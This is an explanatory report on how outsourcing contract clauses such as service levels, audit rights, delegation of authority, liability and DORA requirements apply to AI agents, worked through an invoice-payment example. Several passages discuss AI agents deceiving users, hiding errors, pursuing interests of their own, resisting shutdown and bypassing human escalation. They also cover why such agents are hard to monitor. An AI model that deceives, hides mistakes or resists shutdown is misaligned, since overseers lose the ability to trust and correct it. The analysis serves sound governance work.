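# What outsourcing and managed-service contracts teach about supervising AI agents

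## What an outsourcing contract does and who stands behind an AI agent

In outsourcing, one company (the customer) pays another (the provider) to run part of its business or its computer systems, such as payroll, call centres, insurance claims or data centres. For a continuing IT service, the parties usually sign a managed-service agreement. Outsourcing a business task such as bookkeeping is usually called business process outsourcing. In *Agentic AI and the future of outsourcing* (2026), the technology lawyer Whale explains that companies move high-volume, rules-based work to specialists to cut costs and shift operational risk. The customer is still answerable for this work but no longer sees or directs it, and the contract is its main means of supervision.

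Providers now do some of this work with AI agents. An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text), that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with limited human intervention. Lawyers and buyers have mostly turned to their existing outsourcing contracts to govern these agents. Some think the clauses still work if adapted. Others think the clauses work only on people and companies that respond to incentives. Still others would rather rely mainly on limits built into the software.

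### One contract, clause by clause

Suppose a manufacturer receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and hires a provider to pay them. The provider's clerks check each invoice against the order, enter it in the manufacturer's accounting system and release the payment. The fee is $50,000 a month, or $5 an invoice. These figures are invented.

The contract first sets the **scope**, which is what the provider will do and what it must leave alone. The clerks may pay any invoice that matches an order, up to $10,000. Larger invoices go to the customer's finance manager. When an AI agent takes over the work, the same limits become its delegation of authority, the written list of what it may do, what it may not do and when it must ask a human.

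**Service levels** make "pay the invoices" measurable. In the service level agreement (SLA), the provider promises to pay 99 percent of invoices correctly and by the due date, which allows 100 failures a month. If it misses the target, the customer gets a service credit, which is a reduction in the fee of, for example, 5 percent, or $2,500.

The **right to audit** lets the customer, or someone it appoints, inspect the provider's records, systems, staff and premises. Lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright point out in SCL's *Outsourcing Contracts and AI* (2026) that the right is effective only if the provider must also keep records for the auditor to inspect.

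**Incident notice** covers events that the customer could not discover in time on its own, such as a payment to a fraudster or a leak of suppliers' bank details. The provider must report them within a fixed period, perhaps 24 hours.

**Change control** requires the provider to file a request and get the customer's approval before changing the service, for example by moving the work to another country or using different software.

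The **exit plan** sets out how the relationship ends. The provider hands back the records, explains the process to its successor and keeps paying invoices for, say, three months while the new team settles in.

The last clauses are about money. The **liability cap** is the most a party must pay under the contract. It is usually a multiple of the fees; a cap of twelve months' fees would be $600,000 here. Contracts often add higher "super caps" for named kinds of loss. An **indemnity** is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims. For example, if a supplier sues the customer because the provider leaked the supplier's bank details, the provider covers the customer's losses.

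Real contracts run to hundreds of pages, but they have the same basic parts. The UK government's *Model Services Contract* (2022) has separate schedules for performance levels, audit rights, change control, exit management and staff transfer. It is a template for complex services worth more than £20 million, far more than the invoice contract.

Suppose the provider now replaces its clerks with an AI agent, for the same fee and the same 10,000 invoices. The contract may support this, since many outsourcing contracts already oblige suppliers to look for cheaper and better ways of working, and Whale calls AI an obvious candidate. The customer should still have to approve the change. The lawyers writing for SCL warn that the customer may also need a new licence before it can let an AI agent into its accounting system, because many software licences count human users.

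After the swap, changes also come from new sources. The company that makes the underlying model, the model developer, may release a new version, the provider may reword the AI agent's instructions, and some systems keep learning from each interaction. SCL's lawyers note that under a strict change procedure, a provider could be in breach merely because its system had improved. They would keep the procedure for material changes and cover the rest with continuous testing and a human's power to override or stop the system. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, takes a broader approach and treats material changes to model versions, prompts, permissions and escalation rules as matters for both parties to govern together. The broader approach looks safer for the invoice customer, because a reworded prompt can change which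 invoices the AI agent pays, just as a new model can.

These clauses serve four purposes. Audit and incident notice give the customer information. Service levels with credits attached give the provider an incentive. Scope, change control and exit give the customer control. Liability and indemnity compensate the customer for loss, up to the cap. This grouping is the report's own, not one used in statutes or standard contracts, and the categories overlap. Liability, for example, is also an incentive, because a provider that fears a $600,000 claim will take more care.

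The grouping is useful because each function depends on something different. Information depends on records that somebody can read and trust, and an incentive depends on a party that cares about losing money. Control depends on the customer having a veto, an off switch or another supplier to go to. Compensation depends on a payer who is solvent and within reach of a court. An AI agent may disrupt one of these without affecting the others.

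### Two absences

A legal person is a human being, company or other body that the law allows to own property, make contracts, be sued and pay damages. An AI agent is not a legal person, so, as the British legal magazine Solicitors Journal explains, liability for what it does must pass to a legal person behind it, and it is hard to choose among the programmer, the model developer, the user and the institution that deployed the agent.

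A company can still be responsible for an AI agent's error even though no person did the work.

When the invoice provider replaces its clerks with an AI agent, it remains the same company, with the same bank account and bound by the same contract. If the agent pays an invoice twice, the customer can claim against the provider just as it could if a clerk had done so, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Whale expects suppliers to resist liability for errors once AI is involved, but thinks customers can defend their position if the contract describes a managed service with proper oversight rather than just the supply of technology.

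A provider with forty clerks can also go bankrupt, leaving no solvent company to answer for the work even though many people did it.

Taking the people out of an outsourcing arrangement does different damage from taking out the company. If no people do the work, the clauses that refer to them have nothing to apply to. Outsourcing customers often have the right to demand that a particular employee leave their account, and SCL's lawyers observe that removing staff does nothing for the performance of an AI system. Service credits and indemnities are less affected, because the company paid them even when clerks did the work. If no company is answerable for the work, the customer has no fee to reduce and nobody to sue, however many people or programs did it.

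### Five arrangements

Which absence a customer faces depends on how the AI agent reaches it. Five arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | In the invoice example | Legal persons behind the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A provider runs the function with AI agents | The provider pays the invoices with its own AI agent | The provider, under the outsourcing contract; behind it the model developer and cloud host, usually without a contract with the customer |
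| A provider sells a finished AI agent | The customer subscribes to an invoice-paying AI agent and runs it in its finance department | The seller, for the product; the customer, for its use; the model developer, as the seller's supplier |
| An integrator builds an AI agent in the customer's systems | A consultancy designs and connects it; the customer puts it to work | The integrator, for its design and configuration; the customer; the model developer, often under a direct contract with the customer |
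| The customer builds its own on a rented model | The customer's engineers write it and pay the model developer for access | The customer; the model developer, for the model service only |
| Nobody can trace the deployer | An AI agent of unknown origin sends the customer a forged invoice | Somebody, but nobody the customer can name |

The customer is in the strongest position when a provider runs the whole function, because one company has promised the result. But the provider probably depends on a large model developer or cloud company and has little power to bargain with it, so, as SCL's lawyers expect, it may pass that supplier's terms on to the customer. The customer may then be unable to audit the model, or to recover a loss the model caused, because the provider never obtained those rights itself.

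The seller of a finished AI agent promises much less than an outsourcing provider does. Software sellers typically promise only that the product will be available and work as described, so the customer remains responsible for making sure that 9,900 invoices go out correctly each month.

Integration projects split responsibility most finely. Mayer Brown proposes that whoever had the right and the practical ability to make a decision should bear more of the risk. If the customer insists on a model that the integrator advised against, the integrator will want relief when that model fails. If the integrator chose the tools and configured the AI agent, the customer will expect the integrator to take responsibility for the result. The firm concedes that the principle is hard to apply, since an AI agent's behaviour may depend on the customer's bad data, unwritten business rules, or a change by the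 model developer that neither party controlled.

A customer that builds its own AI agent has nobody to pass the job to. Whale says of outsourced work brought back in-house that the risk of errors comes back with it. The model developer is still a supplier, but it sold access to a model and made no promise about invoices. This is an odd case in terms of the two absences, because no person does the work and the customer itself answers for it, with no outsourcing provider to claim a service credit from.

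The second absence is complete only when the deployer cannot be traced. Some legal person deployed the AI agent that sent the forged invoice, but the customer has no contract with that person and cannot name them in a claim. Solicitors Journal notes that contract law does little for victims who are not party to a contract. Negligence law, the usual route for claims between strangers, also requires a defendant. The customer is left with its own controls, which are the check of each invoice against an order and the $10,000 limit.

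### DORA, a public list of required clauses

Most outsourcing contracts are private, and customers bargain for each clause. For financial firms in the European Union, however, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), lists clauses that contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services must contain. It covers twenty kinds of financial firm, from banks and insurers to crypto-asset and crowdfunding services, but exempts some small firms. According to *DORA*, a guide to the contract clauses by the law firm Bird & Bird, the regulation entered into force on 16 January 2023 and has applied since 17 January 2025.

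The financial firm must obtain the clauses, and it stays fully responsible for its own legal obligations however much it outsources. Suppliers encounter these requirements in contract negotiations, even when they are unregulated technology companies outside the EU. Regulators also oversee the largest suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) records that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published a list of providers critical to the sector in November 2025. The 19 providers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

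DORA requires every ICT contract to describe the service, its service levels and the places where the provider will process data. The contract must also provide for termination rights, the return of data if the provider fails or the contract ends, and help during an incident at no extra cost or at a price fixed beforehand. DORA adds requirements when the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would materially damage the firm's finances, continuity or legal compliance. Those contracts must also include precise performance targets, reporting duties, tested contingency plans, audit rights and a transition period at exit.

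Many of the provisions in DORA's lists serve two of the four functions, information and control. The lists don't mention service credits, indemnities or liability caps. DORA aims to ensure that financial services withstand disruption and recover from it, and it leaves the parties to settle who pays afterwards.

The European Union's definition of an ICT service covers digital and data services provided through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". Metered access to a hosted language model, which runs on a supplier's computers and which the customer reaches over the internet, seems to fit. Simmons & Simmons' *Clarifying the treatment of ICT-enabled financial services under DORA* reports that the European Commission has called the definition intentionally broad and said that each firm must judge its own services.

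The German regulator, BaFin, gives more detail in its guidance paper on AI in financial firms, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025). The paper classifies AI systems as a kind of network and information system, which DORA already regulates, and the model itself as a software asset. It applies the rules on outside suppliers to AI in the cloud, and its case study includes a bank or insurer that uses a cloud company's language model through a programming interface. BaFin describes the paper as non-binding and free of supervisory expectations, but the law firm Jones Day predicts in *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) that supervisors will use it as a de facto benchmark.

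The position is less explicit at EU level. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) says the rules are technology-neutral and that DORA's requirements on outside suppliers remain highly relevant. But it is mainly about attackers who use AI, and it does not settle whether those requirements cover hosted models. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a law firm's advice to suppliers, treats companies that supply the most advanced models to financial firms as ICT service providers and tells them to expect the clauses. That is the better reading for a hosted model in continuous use. It does not fit a model that a bank downloads and runs on its own machines, because no outside company is then providing the model as a service, but the bank's own duties to manage ICT risk still apply.

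If the invoice customer were a bank, replacing clerks with an AI agent could change how the law treats the contract, because an agent that pays invoices around the clock is much easier to describe as a digital service than clerks are. The bank would then have to decide whether paying its suppliers is a critical or important function. It could plausibly conclude that it is not, in which case only the short list would apply and the bank would have to bargain for audit rights and a transition period like any other customer.

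## The case for treating an AI agent as an outsourced service

A company can usually subscribe to an AI agent that pays its invoices, just as it subscribes to accounting software. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) makes the fullest argument for buying the agent as an outsourced service instead. It argues that a seller whose agent acts on the customer's behalf is moving from licensing a tool to providing a service, and that the contract should change to match. Mayer Brown would adapt the outsourcing industry's standard terms, which cover providers that do the work using people, for providers that use AI agents.

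The proposal applies to finished products that do one job, such as handling suppliers' payment queries, where the customer has little or no control over how the AI agent operates. Mayer Brown distinguishes these from general-purpose tools that a customer's own staff program and direct.

### Why subscription terms fit badly

Most business software is now rented as software as a service (SaaS) and runs on the seller's computers. The seller provides access and keeps the software running, and the customer is responsible for how it is used. That division made sense while a person read the software's suggestions and decided what to do. When an AI agent pays invoices, the customer is still responsible for how the product is used but no longer makes the individual decisions.

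SaaS sellers typically promise uptime, often 99.99 percent, which allows about four minutes of downtime a month. An AI agent could meet that target and still pay 500 of the manufacturer's 10,000 invoices wrongly. Mayer Brown would have the service level measure results instead, such as the share of invoices paid correctly.

Many sellers also supply AI products "as is", with no promise of accuracy or fitness for the job. Some sellers of ordinary software at least promise that it works as documented, but AI sellers argue that they cannot, because their systems are probabilistic and can respond differently to the same input. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), if an AI agent wrongly authorises a supplier payment, disclaimers often free the seller from responsibility, and the customer may bear the whole loss even if it configured everything correctly.

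Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) offers two solutions. The seller can become a service provider that runs the AI agent and is responsible for the quality of the work. The customer then has little reason to care about uptime, because the provider has to deal with any outage. If the seller refuses that role, the customer can keep the subscription but add targets for accuracy, errors and turnaround time. Mayer Brown also expects a hybrid, with subscription-style pricing and outsourcing-style commitments on performance, decision logs and indemnities. Pricing may also change. PYMNTS's *Contracting for Agentic AI Is Starting to Look Like Outsourcing* mentions payment per invoice reconciled as one possibility, which is how the invoice provider's $5 fee already works.

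### Writing the delegation of authority

Mayer Brown would define the service as a set of tasks that the provider agrees to complete using AI agents, within a delegation of authority. The customer delegates to the provider, not the software, so the provider is in breach if an agent exceeds its limits.

In the firm's example, an AI agent may offer a customer an on-site service call but may not offer a refund or accept liability for a claim. Separate "policy guardrails" cover how the agent must operate and when it must stop for a person's approval. The invoice customer could fit both sets of rules on one page. The conditions below are invented.

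| The AI agent | When |
|---|---|
| May pay without asking | The supplier is on the approved list, the invoice matches an order and a delivery record, the total is $10,000 or less, the bank account is the one on file, and the supplier's payments for the day stay within $25,000 |
| Must refuse | The customer has already paid the invoice, has blocked the supplier, or is not the company the invoice is addressed to. The AI agent must also refuse any request to add a supplier, change bank details or split an invoice |
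| Must hold the payment and ask the finance manager | The total is above $10,000, the price or quantity does not match, the order or delivery record is missing, the invoice names a new bank account, it resembles an earlier invoice under a different number, the daily limit is reached, or no rule covers the case |

Without the daily limit, a supplier could avoid the $10,000 threshold by splitting a $30,000 bill into four invoices of $7,500. The limit means the AI agent would pay three and hold the fourth. The catch-all at the end matters most, because without it the provider could argue that anything the list left out was allowed. The contract should also state that the payment waits until the finance manager answers, and that silence is not approval.

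Mayer Brown advises customers to specify the exact threshold at which the AI agent must stop and ask. A lower threshold catches more errors but takes more of people's time. Suppose the finance manager's team has to review 700 invoices a month under these rules, at five minutes each, for a total of about 58 hours. Cutting the limit to $2,000 might add 2,000 invoices and bring the total to 225 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a month. Faegre Drinker recommends including this review time in any calculation of what the AI agent saves.

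The threshold also affects who pays for mistakes. Mayer Brown suggests that a provider's indemnity might exclude any action that the AI agent escalated and the customer's reviewer approved. A customer that reviews more invoices may therefore become responsible for more errors. At the $2,000 limit, the team would have about 135 invoices to approve every working day, and it could easily start approving them without checking them carefully.

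### Work judged as if people had done it

Outsourcing providers generally warrant, meaning they promise in the contract, that they will work in a professional, diligent and workmanlike manner, to industry standards. If the invoice provider gave that warranty unchanged, it might cover only the provider's staff. After a double payment, the provider could answer that its engineers had built and monitored the AI agent carefully. Mayer Brown would therefore apply the warranty to the people who create, monitor and maintain the AI agents and, expressly, to the AI agents' own work "as if performed by people".

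Suppose a supplier sends the same bill twice, as invoice 1041 and then as 1041-A. A competent clerk would question the second one. If the AI agent pays both, the provider has probably broken the warranty, whatever went wrong inside the model. The provider probably hasn't broken it if the agent pays a forgery good enough to fool a careful clerk. Mayer Brown accepts that providers generally won't warrant perfection and leaves ordinary error rates to the service levels.

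Comparing AI agents with clerks is complicated because they make different mistakes. An agent might make a third as many errors as the clerks did, yet occasionally pay an invoice that no clerk would have paid. The provider would point to the agent's overall record, and the customer would point to that payment. Mayer Brown's wording seems to favour the customer because it applies the standard to the work itself rather than to an average, but the parties would do better to settle this in the contract.

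Mayer Brown pairs this with a warranty that the service will comply with the law and stay materially within the delegation of authority. The firm expects that the better the customer defines the delegation, the more willing a provider may be to give this warranty. It offers no signed deals as evidence, but the reasoning is plausible. A provider can't guarantee a model's judgment, but it can test whether the AI agent ever pays an invoice above $10,000 and block such payments with ordinary code. Similarly, a provider can check and price a promise to "hold any invoice that names a new bank account", but it would have to guess what "refuse suspicious invoices" covers.

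### Responsibility follows control

These clauses rest on the principle, from Mayer Brown's June 2026 paper on integrators, that each party should bear the risks it controls. In the invoice contract, the customer keeps the list of suppliers and their bank details, so it should bear the loss if it recorded an account number wrongly. The provider chose the model and wrote its instructions, so it should be responsible for an invoice that the AI agent misread.

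Some problems have causes that neither side fully controls, such as a model developer's update, but the parties may also disagree about who made a decision. According to Mayer Brown, integrators prefer to describe their choice of tools as recommendations that the customer accepted. This gives the customer control on paper, even if it lacked the knowledge to choose differently. The firm suggests agreeing on criteria in advance. The integrator may pick any tool that meets them but needs approval for anything else, and the contract sets out how the integrator's liability changes if it proceeds without approval.

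A provider that misses a target will often blame the customer, perhaps for late or inaccurate order records. Under Mayer Brown's approach, this would not automatically excuse the provider. It would have to report the problem promptly, explain its effect, limit the damage where reasonable, carry on with unaffected work, and complete an analysis confirming that the customer's failure caused the missed target. That seems a fair burden for an invoice provider, which has most of the evidence about its own AI agent.

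The June paper also recommends settling who can suspend the AI agent, change its authority, require more human review or undo a software release. A customer that had the right to suspend the agent but ignored a warning would find it harder to blame the provider for later losses.

Sellers can use the same principle. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* notes that sellers may prefer to divide legal compliance duties according to who controls the training data, the systems in which the AI agent runs, or its end use. In most deals the customer controls at least the end use, so the principle helps the customer only if the contract also records what the seller controls.

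### When detailed rules run out

Morgan Lewis' *AI-Enabled Outsourcing* (2026) warns that standard outsourcing terms may not fully address the risks of AI. *Outsourcing in the Age of AI* (2026), from the advisory firm ISG, goes further. It argues that AI is undermining two assumptions on which outsourcing contracts have long relied: that customers pay for people's effort, and that services change slowly enough for contracts to keep up.

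News reports from India's outsourcing industry support the premise. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts as Clients Demand More* (2026) reports that large providers, including TCS and Infosys, increasingly tie fees to results instead of hours worked. Dhruvaraj's *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (2026) found that customers were revisiting contracts before renewal because AI had reduced the time and staff the work needed.

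ISG would keep precise rules for security, privacy, intellectual property, audit and liability. For everything else, it wants the parties to spend less effort predicting every scenario and more on agreeing on principles for making decisions when the facts change. It also recommends a register of AI uses, evidence of testing, and a formal change procedure whenever an AI agent gains materially more autonomy.

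Suppose the invoice provider wants its AI agent to negotiate with suppliers over disputed bills, a task the parties hadn't considered when they signed the contract. One principle might be that the agent gets new powers only after a trial on the customer's own cases. Morgan Lewis describes one such trial, "shadow mode", in which the agent runs alongside the existing process but doesn't affect live decisions until the parties have validated its performance. If the two sides disagree about the results, the agent's existing powers stay the same.

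That default is essential because a promise to collaborate or be transparent is hard to enforce on its own and tends to favour whichever party can hold out longer in a stalemate. ISG's approach works for changing how authority is delegated, but it would be a poor replacement for the $10,000 limit.

### Who signs these terms

The firms making this case sell advice on such contracts. Morgan Lewis advises both buyers and sellers, Mayer Brown offers its clauses as a starting point for both, and ISG helps companies negotiate outsourcing deals and promotes its own pricing framework. All three gain if customers negotiate contracts instead of accepting standard terms. They also see private deals through their work, so their accounts of the market are useful, especially where they report that their preferred clauses are rare.

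Faegre Drinker reported in March 2026 that sellers still supplied most AI agents under standard SaaS agreements with little or no modification, and that outsourcing-style protections were uncommon in off-the-shelf contracts. A month later, Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reported that more deals included accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor results. Sellers were resisting some service terms, it said, but the balance was slowly shifting toward buyers, at least where AI performs critical tasks. Neither firm gives figures.

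Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Only 17 percent of the AI contracts warranted that the product would conform to its documentation, against 42 percent of SaaS contracts. The figures date from early 2025 and cover AI products generally, and Mack describes the AI contracts only as a sampling. Still, this warranty is much weaker than a promise that the product will work as well as people would. If so few sellers gave it, that stronger promise was probably rare.

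Critics of the service model can also point to the large model developers, which show little sign of accepting such terms. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers are responsible for supervising its agentic features and for the actions those features take on their behalf, including payments. OpenAI justifies this by saying that customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give, so here the control principle makes the customer responsible. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make customers responsible for judging whether outputs suit their purpose and where a person should review them. Anthropic also supplies its services "as is" and generally limits its liability to the previous twelve months' fees. Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* found similar disclaimers at every major enterprise AI provider, and adds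 that large financial institutions have the buying power to demand better terms but mostly don't use it.

The best reply is that a company selling an AI agent can accept defined duties to its own customers even when the model developer accepts none, as Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer*, part of a survey of AI companies' terms, points out. The invoice provider could warrant correct payment, include the cost of that risk in its $5 fee and bear any losses it can't recover from the developer. Outsourcing providers have long made promises that their own suppliers would not match. But Mottau and McNamara, in *AI agents*, warn that providers often try to pass their suppliers' terms on to customers, so the customer has to check that the provider has accepted the risk.

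Developers are also moving towards services. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI lets some major customers pay only when the AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* that OpenAI's deployment arm has bought two services firms since May. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Anthropic has formed a similar business, Ode, with two private equity firms. This makes it easier to imagine a developer signing an outsourcing-style contract, but it isn't evidence that any developer has accepted liability for an AI agent's mistakes. If a developer charged $5 for each invoice handled successfully and its agent sent $9,000 to the wrong supplier, the developer would lose its $5 fee and the customer could still lose the $9,000.

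The reply is therefore convincing for a customer that hires a provider to run the whole function, but much less so for one that builds its own AI agent on a rented model, because the developer's terms apply to it directly. Clifford Chance expects sellers to offer better commitments as adoption grows, as they did with SaaS, but thinks buyers of off-the-shelf tools may be unable to negotiate for now. It advises customers with weak contractual protection to consider configuring AI agents so they cannot make high-impact decisions or take irreversible actions.

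## The case that contract controls depend on people

Even if a provider accepted every term that Mayer Brown proposes, the customer might still have little protection. Lawyers developed outsourcing clauses for work that people did, and on one view the clauses succeed only because of how people behave. A clerk who pays a bill twice may lose a bonus or a job, and the clerk's manager wants the customer to renew the contract. Both usually know what the customer would want when no rule covers a situation. If software takes over the clerk's job, the clauses still bind the provider, but these reasons for doing the work well are gone.

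*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who usually knows more about the work and may want something different. The law of agency deals with the same problem by placing duties such as loyalty and obedience to instructions on people who act for others. Kolt uses both the economics and the law as a guide to the risks of AI agents, without arguing that an AI agent is an agent in the legal sense.

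### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

With human agents, incentives come mainly before the work starts, monitoring during it, and enforcement afterwards. Kolt argues that none of these usual controls has a simple counterpart for AI agents.

An incentive, such as a share of profits or a fine, ties what a person gains or loses to what the principal wants. A clerk who will earn $200 for a month without errors has a reason to recheck each total. An AI agent earns no wages and has no use for money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

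Incentives also often address the wrong fault. Kolt contrasts a chief executive who profits at the shareholders' expense with an AI customer service agent that gives wrong information about company policy because the situation is unfamiliar. The executive has the wrong motive, while the AI agent lacks competence. In the invoice example, if a supplier redesigned its bills to show the total before discount where the final total used to be, the AI agent might overpay every bill, and no bonus or fine would help it read the new layout.

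This contrast is a matter of degree. People make honest mistakes too, and Kolt reports that AI agents can deceive their users and that there is limited but growing evidence of them pursuing interests of their own. Still, a bonus would not help prevent an AI agent from hiding an error or misreading a bill.

A designer could try to give the AI agent interests of its own, so that a contract's incentives would affect it. Kolt, citing the philosopher Matthew Oliver, thinks this might backfire. An AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, and agency law exists largely to control such conflicts. Suppose the invoice AI agent kept its own balance and lost $1 for each late payment. It would have a reason to pay a doubtful invoice on time instead of holding it for the finance manager. An AI agent that valued its own freedom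 would have a reason to resist shutdown, one of the few sanctions that work on software. The same objection applies to some proposals to give AI systems legal status and their own assets.

Monitoring was incomplete even when people did the work. A company that hires an outside engineer because it lacks the expertise may be unable to tell whether the engineer followed the safety standards. AI agents are harder to monitor because they work fast, in large volumes and sometimes unpredictably. Kolt also cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on how hard it is for people to check systems that are supposed to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways. Monitoring also only finds problems, so somebody still has to act on them.

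The argument is weakest here, and Kolt supplies much of the evidence against it. AI agents can record their activities automatically and in detail, and researchers can run experiments on them that they could not run on people. The invoice customer probably never had a record of why a clerk approved a bill, but it could have an entry for each of the AI agent's 10,000 decisions. However, it lacks the people to read those entries, which would take 333 hours a month at two minutes each.

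Enforcement means ending the relationship, imposing legal penalties such as fines, or applying informal sanctions such as damage to reputation. Kolt sees no clear way to fine, imprison or shame an AI agent, which by default values neither money nor freedom. Ending the relationship is possible, though it may be expensive if the customer depends on the AI agent, and some AI agents may be able to resist. It also achieves less than dismissing a careless clerk, which warns the other clerks, because switching off an AI agent warns only the company that runs it.

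### The gaps that people fill

Contracts also rely on people to deal with whatever the parties didn't write down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system's goals with writing a contract. An ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would set the reward for every action in every possible situation, but in practice almost nobody can write one. Even a promise that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, has unwritten exceptions. Neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

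Parties leave gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting costs money and because a court couldn't verify some of the facts. They also leave some gaps on purpose, since they may prefer to renegotiate when they know more or to let a judge decide. Sometimes they omit a target because it would distort the rest of the work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the example of a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. The invoice provider earns $5 an invoice, but it can pay its clerks a salary so that they have no reason to rush a strange-looking bill. It then relies on the clerks to be conscientious, which an AI agent will be only if it is designed that way.

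The paper's main example, borrowed from earlier AI safety research, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its designers rewarded it for moving boxes and did not penalise it for breaking things. A human mover with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. A fixed rule about vases would not work as well, because the right choice depends on the circumstances. If the boxes held urgent medical equipment, most people would let the vase break, but perhaps not if the patients considered it sacred.

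Agency law relies on the same kind of judgment. As Kolt explains, it requires human agents to interpret their instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask what the principal meant. The duty of loyalty saves the principal from having to list everything the agent must not do.

The delegation of authority for invoices also has gaps, even though it includes a rule to hold any payment that no other rule covers. Suppose an approved supplier bills $8,000 for pumps, and the bill matches the order and the delivery record. It meets every written condition for payment, but the warehouse has told the accounts team that the pumps arrived cracked. A clerk would hold the payment, just as a buyer would refuse to pay for the rotten peas, but an AI agent that followed the written conditions exactly would pay.

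This part of the argument is dated. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about systems that pursue a reward their designers specified, and Kolt (2025), in the preprint of *Governing AI Agents*, notes that their analysis predates how developers now build AI agents. Today's models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so a good one would probably recognise cracked pumps as a reason to hold the payment, if it received the warehouse's message.

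Knowing the norm is only part of why the mover avoids the vase. The mover also expects to suffer for breaking it, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that penalties from outside "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They suggest building in a penalty for actions a community would judge wrongful. The model developer would have to do much of that work, and the invoice customer usually has no contract with the developer.

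Shared norms also make people's behaviour predictable, which is why people are willing to sign incomplete contracts. The customer can guess how a competent clerk will treat the cracked pumps. It may also guess correctly about an AI agent, but a model update could later change the agent's behaviour.

### Trust between the two companies

If goodwill fills the gaps in outsourcing contracts, customers who have good relationships with their vendors should get better results. Research supports this, but studies differ on how goodwill and written terms affect each other.

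*Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) used survey data on how companies bought information services to test the belief that detailed contracts signal distrust and so damage the relationship. Managers tended to combine more customised contracts with more trust and cooperation, and the two together helped improve performance. In *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, an article from his university, WashU, Zenger describes a survey of senior corporate managers and suggests that explicit terms make it easier for trust to form because they reduce how much trust a customer needs.

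*Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing* (Rai, Keil and colleagues, 2012) examined 335 outsourced business processes, a category that includes invoice payment. Contract terms and the relationship between customer and vendor both helped to explain how satisfied customers were, but the relationship mattered more. Trust could also replace some contractual controls, whereas Poppo and Zenger had found that the two strengthened each other.

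The two findings have opposite implications for a customer that trusts an AI agent less than it trusted the clerks. If trust and contract terms reinforce each other, the terms will also be less effective. If one can replace the other, the customer can compensate with a stricter contract, as Mayer Brown proposes. Neither study settles the question, because they measured different outcomes and predate AI agents of this kind.

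Both studies also concern trust between companies, much of which depends on executives and account managers who stay when the clerks leave. A customer that has worked well with its provider for ten years keeps that history when an AI agent takes over the invoices, but it loses the clerks who knew its suppliers.

### Removing staff and demanding repairs

Norton Rose Fulbright's lawyers, writing for SCL about outsourcing contracts under English law, reach a similar view from the clauses themselves. Besides having an employee removed, customers can often require a named person to work on their account or supervise the provider's staff more closely. The lawyers expect such supervision to help little when the AI agent works autonomously and opaquely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that fits this problem. The customer keeps formal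 authority, the right to decide, but may lose real authority, the capacity to put its decision into practice.

After a breach, the provider commonly has to find the root cause, write a repair plan and carry it out. Suppose the clerks get 300 invoices wrong in one month, three times what the service level allows. The provider finds that two new clerks didn't know how to handle credit notes. It trains them, and the errors stop. If an AI agent makes the same errors, SCL's lawyers warn, the provider may be unable to identify the cause or refuse to share details of a system it considers proprietary. Repairing the agent could require a major overhaul, whereas a provider can often repair traditional software by fixing a bug or restoring an earlier version.

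The lawyers suggest that the provider should instead confirm that its AI system is accurate enough for the customer's purpose, complies with the law and does not unlawfully discriminate. The provider should also hand over technical documentation. They accept that this is unlikely to make a provider improve a poor system quickly, but the customer would know more about how the system should perform and would have grounds for a claim.

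They are right about removing employees but may be too pessimistic about repairs, because a provider can fix many of a model's mistakes without explaining them. It could run the 300 failed invoices again, notice that 280 of them involve credit notes, and send all credit notes to a person until a new version handles them correctly. The customer could check that this worked without learning how the model works internally. The parties could also rewrite the personnel clauses to name the engineer who maintains the AI agent.

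### Penalties on the provider

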